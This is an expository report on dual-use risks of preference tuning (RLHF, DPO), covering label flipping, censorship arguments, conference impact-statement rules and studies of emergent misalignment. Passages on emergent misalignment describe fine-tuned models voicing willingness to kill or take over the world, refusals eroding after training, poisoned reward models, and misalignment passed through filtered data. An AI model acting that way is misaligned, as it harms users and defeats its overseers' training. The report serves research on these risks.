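# Do Applied Preference-Tuning Papers Notice Dual-Use Harms?

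## What are preference tuning and dual use?

Preference tuning trains a machine learning model on comparisons between outputs. The trainer takes two outputs for the same input, marks one as better, and adjusts the model to produce more outputs like it. AI developers adopted the method largely to make language models helpful and harmless, and they still rely heavily on it to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot that answers politely and declines some requests. Researchers have since used it to tune recommender systems to get more clicks, image-reading models to describe pictures more accurately, and chatbots to persuade more people.

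Many of the people who write and review these newer papers do not work on safety. A method for producing more of what someone prefers can serve bad preferences as well as good ones, and the question is whether the papers acknowledge this. Nobody seems to have measured that directly, so the answer has to come from indirect evidence. Interpreting that evidence requires some care because "dual use" has at least two meanings in the literature, and a paper can do well under one and badly under the other.

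### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Suppose a customer asks a subscription service's chatbot how to cancel. One answer lists the steps. The other praises the service, offers a discount, and gives the steps at the end. An annotator looking for the more helpful answer picks the first, and the pair goes into a dataset with thousands of others. People usually find choosing between two answers easier than writing a good one from scratch, which is much of the format's appeal.

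The annotator can be a model instead of a person. In one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a sentiment classifier to label pairs of continuations of a film review. The preferred continuation was the one the classifier rated more positive.

To learn from such choices, a trainer needs some assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and it makes the probability of choosing one answer over another depend on their scores:

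$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. DPO relies on this property, as described below.

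### RLHF and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three phases. Developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on good examples of the task. Next they sample pairs of answers from it, collect preferences, and fit a reward model, a network whose scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. In the last phase they train the language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that score well, minus a penalty:

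$$\text{maximise} \quad \text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL term measures how far the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

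This process is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) therefore treats RLHF as one of a larger family of preference fine-tuning methods, with DPO as the leading method among those that train directly on the preference data.

The shortcut rests on some algebra. For any reward function, the penalised objective above has a known best solution: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

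$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, a number that training tries to make small. It starts from the log-probability ratio $\rho$ of each output, which is positive when the model has become more likely to produce that output than it was at the start:

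$$\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss then compares the ratios of the two outputs in a pair:

$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred output (the "winner"), $y_l$ the rejected one (the "loser"), and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of such triples. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that dataset.
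- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\beta$ is the same positive constant as in RLHF, $\sigma$ is the logistic function again, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The quantity $m$ is the margin. It is large when the model has moved towards the preferred output and away from the rejected one.

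### What happens when the labels change places

In the example of the customer who wants to cancel, the model partway through training might be about 7.4 times as likely as its frozen copy to give the plain list of steps (a log-probability ratio of +2) and about 0.37 times as likely to give the sales pitch (a log-probability ratio of −1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55. An unchanged model would have a margin of zero and a loss of about 0.69, so this one has made some progress.

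If we swap the labels and change nothing else, the margin becomes −0.3 and the loss about 0.85. Training then lowers the loss by making the sales pitch more likely relative to the list. The pair also affects training slightly more than before, because DPO weights each pair by how badly the model currently ranks it, and that weight rises from about 0.43 to 0.57.

For any given pair of outputs, only the labels determine the direction of the loss. Nothing else in the formula represents helpfulness or honesty. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) argues that alignment methods in general serve whoever sets the values, and this is one small example. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) shows the dependence on labels in its notation by writing the label as a plus or minus sign in front of the margin.

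Luo and colleagues' experiments also give some idea of how closely a trained model follows its labels. They ran DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with 19,852 comparisons, flipping a random share of the labels, and used a separate reward model to compare the results with DPO trained on the clean labels. The win rate fell from 50.0% with no flips to 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and 34.5% with 30% flipped. Because the errors were random, they made the model worse but did not reverse its behaviour. Luo and colleagues propose a remedy that discounts or reverses the comparisons a fitted model contradicts, and it works well against such noise. However, it relies on most of the labels being right, so it would find no outliers to correct in a dataset where every label favours the sales pitch.

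DPO's simplicity made it popular and also makes it easy to redirect. Rafailov and colleagues presented it as lowering the barrier to training on preferences and suggested also using it for generative models in other media. Two years later, there were enough variants for Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) to sort them into four branches in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*. They expected the method to spread preference learning across many domains.

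### Two definitions of dual use

In export law, "dual use" covers goods with both civilian and military applications. Hovy and Spruit (2016), in *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, brought the phrase into natural language processing (NLP), the study of computer methods for human language. They broadened it considerably to cover the unintended harms of research. For example, analyzing writing style can help determine who wrote a historical text, but it can also expose an anonymous dissident. Techniques that detect fake reviews can also generate them.

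In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use more narrowly, drawing partly on a survey of people in the field. They restrict the term to the malicious reuse of code, data, models and other artefacts whose makers had no harmful intent. They exclude unintended secondary harms, such as gender disparities in machine translation, and tasks whose main use they already consider harmful, such as predicting which offenders will reoffend.

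They also complain that the older definition leaves out malicious reuse. They have a point about the wording, since a censor who borrows a text classifier intends the consequences. But most of the older examples involve malicious reuse, and Hovy and Spruit explicitly ask researchers to watch how other people appropriate their technology. The disagreement is over what else counts as dual use. A recommender that keeps people scrolling late into the night, without malice from anyone, is a dual-use problem under the broad definition but not the narrow one.

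van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, compares the two and picks the broad one for a small survey of researchers who work on text generation. Even the broad version has an edge. The survey report sets aside the poor treatment of the crowdworkers who rate model outputs, on the ground that researchers can simply treat them better. One of the 23 respondents rejected the whole exercise as ridiculous, since one could ask the same about matches, a hammer or a kitchen sink. van Miltenburg replies that academics have a privileged position and owe society some thought about its effects. That seems true, but it does not quite meet the objection. The respondent is right that "this could be misused" tells a reader nothing when it fits every tool ever made. It does not follow that nothing specific remains to be said. A paper that tunes a chatbot on whichever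 messages changed people's minds, true or not, has a problem that hammers lack.

In this report, dual use means that research made for a beneficial purpose can also be used for a harmful one. This is closer to the narrow definition but does not require malice, since a firm that swaps the labels in the cancellation example may only want the revenue. The harms that only the broad definition covers have separate names here, because they still matter for judging what authors notice.

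### Three kinds of harm

*Misuse by others* happens when somebody uses a method or model for a purpose its authors did not intend. In the film-review experiment, for example, Rafailov and colleagues used positive reviews as a clean test of their algorithm, but a seller of fake reviews could want the same model for its output.

*Harm from the intended objective* can occur when a system works as designed and nobody misuses it. For example, if a recommender learns from clicks and succeeds in getting more of them, some users may spend more time on it than they would choose on reflection.

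*Side effects of training* are changes that nobody asked for. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. The DPO formula shows how this can happen. In the worked example, ratios of +2 and −1 gave a margin of 0.3. Ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin and the same loss, although both outputs are now less likely than before training. Razin and colleagues found that the preferred output tends to lose more probability when the model represents the two outputs in similar ways, and that the lost probability can go to outputs with the opposite meaning. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often made "Yes" much more likely. Removing the pairs with the most similar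 outputs from the data largely prevented the loss of refusals.

ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics, uses a related division in its checklist for authors. Under dual use, the checklist covers technology that works correctly when used as intended, technology that gives incorrect results when used as intended, and misuse, whether deliberate or not. Incorrect results only partly overlap with side effects. A medical chatbot that gives a wrong diagnosis has failed at its own task, and an ordinary accuracy test may well reveal this. The same test would not reveal that a chatbot had stopped refusing dangerous requests while getting better at diagnosis.

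### Which papers count, and how to read them

In this report, an *applied paper* uses preference tuning to improve performance on a particular task and is not presented as safety research. The *Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, define a similar category, "Use-Inspired" papers, whose main contribution is to meet the needs of a specific real-world application. The two categories do not fully overlap, since a Use-Inspired paper's application could itself be a safety problem.

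A *safety venue* is a conference, workshop or track whose stated subject is the safety, ethics or governance of AI, such as FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. NeurIPS as a whole does not count, even though it publishes plenty of safety research.

Some papers don't fit neatly into these categories. For example, a paper might tune an image-reading model to stop describing objects that are not in the picture, and advertise the result as "trustworthy". That word comes from safety research, and inventing fewer objects does make the model more reliable. But describing pictures more accurately also makes it more useful for surveillance. Such a paper counts as applied unless its stated aim is to reduce harm.

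This report later places each paper on a five-step scale. The example in the right-hand column is a hypothetical paper that tunes the subscription chatbot to keep more customers.

| Step | What the paper contains | Imagined example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of harm | The limitations cover dataset size and computing cost |
| 2 | A general disclaimer | "Like any technology, our system could be misused" |
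| 3 | A named harm | "Chatbots can pressure customers into staying" |
| 4 | A harm traced to the paper's own method | "We preferred whichever answer kept the customer, so the model learns to hide the way out" |
| 5 | A mitigation carried out | The authors remove pairs that reward hiding the steps, and retrain |

A paper's score is the highest step it reaches. Technical limitations do not count as a mention of harm. The limitations passage in the original DPO paper, for example, covers generalisation, over-optimisation, model size and evaluation, and on its own would stay at step 1. A proposal that future work should add safeguards does not reach step 5, because nobody has added them yet. The type of harm discussed also matters, because the subscription paper could warn at length about hackers and still miss the harm in its own objective.

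Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, published a comparable four-level scale: a paper does not mention negative potential, mentions it without discussing it, discusses it, or deepens the reader's understanding of it. They had pairs of annotators independently read 40% of the papers in their sample and reported substantial agreement. Their scale measures how deeply a paper discusses negative potential, while the five steps measure how closely a stated harm connects to the method and whether the authors acted on it.

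The five-step scale has had no such check. It is a reading aid made for this purpose, not a validated instrument, and two careful readers might well disagree about whether a paper only names a harm or also traces it. A low step is not always a fault. ACL Rolling Review expects many submissions to be foundational work with no particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks where they can see a path to one. Recommenders, camera systems and persuasive chatbots are usually close to an application.

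## Can a method built for a narrow use be turned to harm?

Some of the people who developed preference tuning thought from early on that it could be turned to harm. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic described using RLHF to turn language models into assistants. Near the end, they warned that the same techniques could serve censorship, fraud and misinformation, since someone who can optimise for "harmless" can "flip the sign" and get a harmful system. They also worried about ordinary commercial uses, especially if companies added objectives such as user engagement and persuasion.

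In a footnote, Bai and colleagues recall that researchers tuning GPT-2, an early language model, on human preferences in 2019 made a coding error that reversed the sign of the objective. The model learned to produce negative sentiment, but it still wrote natural language. This fluency matters because a reversed objective might have produced only gibberish, which is no use to anybody.

To collect harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and pick the *more harmful* of two responses at each turn. The raw choices therefore favoured harm, and the researchers had to reverse them to train a harmless assistant. Yet one page before their warning about flipping the sign, while urging other laboratories to publish their data, they wrote that language models can do harm but "no such argument can be made for alignment data". The two passages seem to contradict each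 other. Sharing the data may still be justified, since outsiders can't check safety research without it, but that benefit has to outweigh a risk the researchers themselves describe.

### The argument about censorship

Ball and Hackemann develop the worry into a full argument, which they presented at ICML, a large machine learning conference, in 2026. It has roughly four premises:

1. Alignment methods make a model behave in line with somebody's intentions and values. Nothing in the methods limits whose values, or which.
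2. Somebody has to specify those values. A developer who picks preference pairs that favour an ideology, and annotators who share it, can get a model that promotes it.
3. Some governments and companies want to control what people read, and they either train the largest models or can put pressure on the firms that do.
4. People increasingly get their information from these models. A survey of six countries found that weekly use of generative AI rose from 18% to 34% between 2024 and 2025.

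They conclude that each improvement in alignment also improves the means of censorship and manipulation. Training that makes a model harder to trick into giving out bomb recipes can also make it harder to trick into discussing a massacre that a government wants forgotten. To avoid settling every dispute about free speech, they count only clear cases as misuse, meaning those that violate internationally recognised human rights or that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

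The claim about values is nearly true by definition, and the DPO loss is an instance of it. The argument therefore depends mostly on evidence that powerful actors really do this, and most of that evidence concerns China. Rules in force there since August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes each developer prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model answers safely, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of the refusal prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann take these figures from a 2024 account by Lin. They also cite reports that Chinese chatbots decline to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

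This is good evidence that a government wants censored models and gets them, but much weaker evidence that preference tuning produces them. A developer can make a model refuse a required list of prompts in several ways. Journalists at the *Financial Times* saw one Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which looks like a filter acting on finished text. Elon Musk's company apparently shifted the politics of its chatbot Grok by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede each conversation. Some Western models also give censored answers in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in it has already been censored. None of these cases shows that preference tuning was the cause, though it would be a natural way to teach a model to refuse.

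Ball and Hackemann focus on the companies that train large models and the states that can pressure them. They set aside downstream fine-tuners, who adapt finished models, because they have fewer resources and reach fewer users. That is reasonable for national censorship, but it leaves a gap for applied papers, because downstream fine-tuners are the people who would find those papers useful. A shopping site or a political campaign can't decide what a whole country reads, but there are many of them, and a recommender can have millions of users without its owner training a large model from scratch.

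Ball and Hackemann consider the objections that the risk is serious enough to stop alignment research and that adults should be free to get whatever they ask for. They answer that people have already died by suicide after conversations with poorly aligned chatbots, that safeguards hinder criminals, and that the stakes will rise as AI acts more independently. They would rather have models compete and let outsiders test them for censorship.

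Others would say that this danger is exaggerated, because courts and laws such as the EU's AI Act prevent this kind of abuse in liberal democracies. Those who warn of it reply that this assumes a strong rule of law and an ability to check foreign models, and that in the United States free-speech law might even protect a company that slants its own chatbot. Another objection is that governments have other tools and can simply ban the models they dislike. They don't answer this directly, but one answer is that people would still want a chatbot after a ban on foreign ones, and China both keeps Western models out and regulates its own. The objection still matters for any claim about research, because if a government would have censored its chatbots anyway, and about as well, then the researchers who improved the method contributed little.

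### Is the algorithm neutral?

A common reply is that the algorithm does no harm by itself. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear version of this reply. The paper addresses a technical weakness. DPO can go wrong if the reference model is a poor match for whatever produced the answers in the dataset, and other methods can go wrong if their model of people's preferences is inaccurate. Xu and colleagues combine the reference model and the preference model so that the bias depends on the product of their errors and disappears if either model is right.

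The paper's impact statement concedes that tuning a model to one group's preferences may disadvantage others, and that a model can pick up harmful behaviour from harmful preference data. It then says, "The alignment algorithm itself does not produce harmful content." According to the statement, such outcomes arise only when someone optimises the model for harmful preferences, so the remedy is to manage the dataset carefully.

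This is fair as a claim about what usually happens, but the word "only" is too strong. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, nobody had expressed a harmful preference, yet for some training prompts the model had written two refusals before DPO and complied afterwards.

Bai and colleagues found something similar with more ordinary causes. They trained some preference models (their name for reward models) mainly on comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful and honest answer. These models did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful of two answers. Assistants that learned from helpfulness data alone were also far easier to provoke into harmful output. Xu and colleagues' sentence would be true if "harmful" meant any preference that leads to harm, but readers could then no longer use it to identify which datasets to worry about.

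Even if the data always determines the direction, the algorithm still affects how closely a model follows the data and how much money and skill that takes. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) acknowledge this in the ethics section of *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, writing that advances in alignment could "lower barriers to developing more capable models that might be misused". Their own paper is an unlikely example, because its main experimental finding is that a particular training method tends to fail. Xu and colleagues do offer a better tool, but they discuss the data instead. Neither paper explains what its work would make easier, or for whom.

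### What a paper hands over

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) distinguishes between a technique failing to prevent misuse and a technique making misuse easier, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. It is a philosophy paper about artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical systems that outdo people at virtually every intellectual task. Much of its argument therefore concerns catastrophes that current models could not cause, but this distinction already applies to current techniques.

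Some researchers think that many alignment techniques make misuse easier, because a model that ignores instructions and behaves unpredictably is hard to use for anything, including crime. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method, a form of RLHF in which a model supplies the feedback, makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". How much easier misuse becomes depends on a person's access to the model. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to trick it. Retraining it with RLHF requires at least access to a fine-tuning service from the developer. A person who has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can do nearly anything with it, including removing its safety training.

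The same reasoning works for whatever a paper's authors publish:

| What the authors publish | What someone with a harmful aim still has to supply |
|---|---|
| Equations and a description | A programmer, suitable data, a model and computing time |
| Working code | Suitable data, a model and computing time |
| Preference pairs | Training code, a model and computing time, and perhaps a swap of the labels |
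| A reward model | Training code, a model and computing time, but no new judgements about which outputs are better |
| Weights of the tuned model | A computer to run it on |

Someone who wanted to tune a model on harmful preferences could use the code that Xu and colleagues published, but they could also use DPO, which is free and well documented. When another model judged summaries of Reddit posts, the new method beat seven variants of DPO in 57.5% to 98.5% of cases. On general conversation, one version of it did about as well as ordinary DPO. DPO would probably have been good enough for most harmful purposes. So the neutrality reply holds up fairly well here, though mostly because the paper adds little to what a misuser already has.

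The reply is much weaker for a paper that publishes a reward model for, say, how strongly a message moves voters. The expensive part of such a project is finding out which messages work, and anyone who downloads the reward model gets that information. It would therefore be unfair to blame all the harm on somebody else's data.

Anyone who misused one DPO variant would have managed with another, but together the variants have made preference tuning cheaper and more reliable for everyone. Although it would be unreasonable to hold one paper responsible for the whole trend, the availability of other methods can't excuse all the papers at once.

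### Toxicity in drug discovery

Urbina and colleagues (2022) worked with a drug-discovery model that proposed new molecules and penalised those it predicted to be toxic. In the best-known deliberate sign flip, they reversed this penalty as an exercise for a conference on weapons control. The model then proposed many molecules that it predicted to be extremely poisonous, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the case as evidence that specialised AI can already predict new and highly toxic chemicals.

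The molecule example is only an analogy for preference tuning. Its toxicity score came from chemical data rather than people's choices between outputs, and predicting a molecule is far from producing a weapon. The people who reversed the penalty were also experts who already had the model.

Still, two things carry over. First, a system needs some representation of harm to avoid it, and the same representation can guide a search for harm. This was true of the toxicity penalty, and it is true of a reward model that has learned to recognise dangerous answers. Second, Urbina and colleagues said they had not thought about this use before the invitation arrived, despite years of work in the field. They weren't careless, and toxicity was already a term in their objective, so a team tuning a recommender for clicks could easily miss something less obvious.

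### When narrow training has broad effects

In all of these cases, someone reverses an objective or could do so. Work on *emergent misalignment* suggests that fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far outside its training task. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, in reply to unrelated questions, the model sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world, though nothing of the kind appeared in the training data. A comparison model trained on secure code did not behave this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect also disappeared when the training examples presented the same flawed code as educational, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

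How often models trained on insecure code give misaligned answers depends heavily on who measures it and how. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original researchers found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected for showing interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 ended the friendship if it had trained on secure code, and confronted the traitor with a gun if it had trained on insecure code. GPT-4o again became more misaligned, but only two of 12 open-weight models, both very large, did so in both training runs. A separate study of open-weight models, summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found rates well under 1%.

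Other training data can produce much higher rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that, after narrow training on medical, financial or sports data, models gave misaligned answers to between 26.8% and 34.5% of prompts outside the training domain. The models, questions and scoring rules all differ between these studies, so averaging their results wouldn't be very useful. Only some models show the effect, and a team can't tell whether its own model does without testing it.

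Nearly all of this work used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) also reports the effect after reinforcement learning, which is closer to RLHF but doesn't have to involve preference pairs.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) comes closest to testing preference tuning itself. Puri and Prakash wrote pairs of answers to requests for advice, one sound and one plausible but harmful, and labelled the harmful one as preferred. They then trained several kinds of model on 1,000 pairs, either all medical or all financial, and tested them on 799 new pairs from eight areas of life.

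| What Puri and Prakash trained | Harmful answer ranked higher, Llama-based | Harmful answer ranked higher, Qwen-based |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, before training | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| Language model, supervised fine-tuning | 54–56% | 46–47% |
| Language model, DPO | 67–71% | 30–31% |
| Reward model, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model, after training | 88–98% | 92–96% |

DPO made the Llama-based model more likely to produce the harmful answer than the sound one in about two thirds of the pairs, but it hardly changed the Qwen-based model. When Puri and Prakash had the DPO-trained models answer open questions, none of 800 answers was misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO formula works the same way in both directions, but the starting models had already had a good deal of training towards sound answers, and 1,000 reversed pairs did not undo it.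 This is evidence against the idea that a little bad preference data makes a chatbot generally malicious, though it comes from one study with one set of training choices, and more data might give a different result.

Reward models did far worse. In seven areas that the training data did not cover, the Llama-based reward model went from never scoring harmful advice higher to doing so in 86% to 97% of pairs, depending on the dataset used to train it. It lost only about five points on a standard benchmark and still outscored the unmodified Qwen-based reward model. Someone choosing a reward model by overall score could easily pick the harmful one, although checking its safety score would reveal a drop of 7 to 11 points. Puri and Prakash point out that people routinely download reward models from public sites and use them unchanged. A chatbot trained against this one would receive higher scores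 for harmful advice.

Their control experiment is closer to what an applied team might do. They trained the same reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. It then scored harmful advice above sound advice in 9.5% of the test pairs, and in 22% of the medical ones. On average it still scored sound advice higher, but by a much smaller margin than before. Training for politeness, a goal few reviewers would question, again led to some harm even though none of the training preferences were harmful.

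The emergent misalignment results come from training on deliberately bad advice, which applied researchers rarely do, but Puri and Prakash mention a case closer to applied work. Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on examples of gaming a scoring rule, and broader misalignment still appeared after they had filtered out anything harmful. A model that learns to get clicks by exploiting quirks of the click data might be behaving in a similar way, though no one seems to have checked.

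The careful dataset management that Xu and colleagues recommend may also have to track which model produced the data, not just what the data contains. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers used the insecure code to make a model misaligned, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, even though a person reading the numbers would have found nothing wrong. This is relevant to applied teams, which often use models to write or label their preference pairs.

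Stopping training early is a simple precaution that may prevent much of this. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the improvement on the task. But to know when to stop, a team has to test for misalignment, and it will only do that if it has thought of the possibility.

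### What would show that a paper contributed to a harm?

These experiments establish that harm is possible. Showing capability diffusion, the spread of a technique from the task it was built for to other tasks and users, also requires evidence of what people went on to do. Suppose a research team publishes a paper on tuning a chatbot to hold longer conversations and releases the reward model. Two years later, many users of a popular companion app say they can't stop talking to it. We would still need to find out whether the paper contributed.

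An investigator would first need to show that the app harms people and that the training causes the harm. If the company had randomly given some users an older version, for instance, the investigator could compare how the two groups slept, or how many tried to quit and failed. Complaints alone would not be enough, because lonely people may both use the app more and feel worse.

There also has to be evidence linking the app to the paper. A configuration file that names the reward model would be excellent evidence, as would an engineer's testimony. A citation is weaker, since people often cite work they never use. A resemblance between the app's behaviour and the paper's results is weaker still, because many kinds of training can produce a clingy chatbot. For surveillance, patents that cite vision research provide some of this evidence, but a patent doesn't show that a product was deployed.

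The hardest part is showing that the paper made a difference. The investigator could retrain the chatbot with the best alternative available at the time, on the same budget, and see how long users stay. If they stay nearly as long, the paper contributed little, even if its link to the chatbot is clear. This test is feasible for a reward model or a dataset, which can be replaced, but much harder for an idea. Nobody can rerun the past few years without DPO, so the best available evidence might be whether harmful uses became more common or cheaper soon after a method appeared and among the people who adopted it.

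None of the cases above meets all these conditions. Chinese censorship is a real harm, but there is no documented link between it and a particular method. The drug-discovery case is fully documented, but nobody was harmed. Puri and Prakash measured the effect of their training, but only in a laboratory. No published study seems to have traced a harm back to a single preference-tuning paper. That is only weak evidence that such harms are rare, because companies seldom disclose how they train their products and few people have looked.

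It would be unfair to expect this kind of proof from authors, who write their impact statements before anyone has used the work. But they can know what they are publishing, who could use it, and how much work it would save them. For example, an author who releases a reward model for longer conversations can foresee that someone could use it to build a companion app.

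## What do conferences ask authors to say about harm, and what do authors write?

Computer scientists publish mostly at conferences, so a conference's submission rules can affect nearly everyone in a field. Since 2020, several large conferences have used those rules to make authors think about the harm their work could do. The resulting statements and checklists are the best record of what researchers write when asked about harm, but most of that material is about machine learning in general, and much of it is older than DPO.

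### The rules at NeurIPS, ICML and the ACL conferences

In 2020, NeurIPS introduced a requirement that every paper include a "broader impact" statement discussing the work's ethical aspects and future consequences, both good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) reports that the official instructions were short. For theoretical papers, the organisers supplied a sentence that authors could use: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

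A year later, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors now had to answer whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts, according to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021). By 2024, the question covered positive and negative impacts together, as shown in the checklist reprinted in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024). Authors may put the discussion anywhere in the paper and don't need a separate section for it. In its 2026 guidance for reviewers of papers on datasets and evaluation, NeurIPS adds that answering "no" to some checklist questions is typically not grounds for rejection, and that authors should get credit for being open about possible harm.

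Accepted papers include the whole checklist at the end, with the guidelines for each item. The copy in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), an otherwise unrelated paper on training AI agents, includes guidance relevant to preference tuning. NeurIPS expects much of the research it publishes to be foundational, but it wants authors to point out any direct path to a harmful application. For example, authors who improve the quality of generative models can legitimately mention deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), but those who invent a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks do not need to mention that it could help people train deepfake generators faster.

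A team that proposes a new DPO variant could argue either that the NeurIPS exemption applies, because the variant is a general training algorithm, or that it doesn't, because the variant's whole purpose is to change what generative models produce. A team that uses DPO to get more clicks for a recommender would find it much harder to claim the exemption, because it has already chosen an application. Like the ACL checklist, the NeurIPS guidelines cover harms from technology that works as intended, so an applied team that follows them closely should find most of the harms this report is about.

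Another checklist item covers safeguards for models and data with a high risk of misuse. Its examples are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, but not reward models or preference pairs. Authors who think their release poses no such risk can answer "not applicable", so the safeguard depends on authors noticing the risk.

ICML still has a separate impact statement, which doesn't count toward the eight-page limit in its 2026 call for papers. However, ICML's paper template has offered authors a stock sentence for work whose consequences are the usual ones for machine learning. Authors who use it state, roughly, that their work aims to advance the field and that none of its many possible consequences needs highlighting. A statement with only that sentence would stay at step 1 of the five-step scale, because it mentions no harm. ICML is more demanding in other cases.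 For instance, authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material are supposed to acknowledge and address this in the impact statement.

The ACL conferences use a checklist with 23 questions, two of which every author must answer about the paper as a whole. One of these is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Authors must either name the section that discusses the risks or explain why they answered "no". ACL Rolling Review doesn't reject papers for a "no", but it can reject them without review if the authors systematically leave out the section numbers and reasons. Its examples of risk include disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance and the environmental damage from training huge models, so an author who discusses only carbon emissions could truthfully answer "yes".

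### How many authors write anything?

Nearly all authors wrote something in 2020, when NeurIPS required a broader impact statement. Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers at that year's conference and looked for authors who had in effect opted out, for example by writing "Not applicable". They assumed that any statement over 60 words was a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones. They counted 185 opt-outs, about 10% of all papers, including 45 of the 74 statements they found ambiguous.

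A quarter of the theory papers opted out, but only 2% of the application papers did. Statements in application papers were also longer, averaging 203 words compared with 117 for theory. This is mildly encouraging for applied preference tuning, since people who build something for a particular use seem to find it easier to think of consequences. The pattern was weaker in computer vision, where the 96 papers averaged 166 words, slightly below the conference average of 169. The 35 papers on language averaged 340 words, but this falls to 223 without OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an early large language model, which had a statement of 4,337 words.

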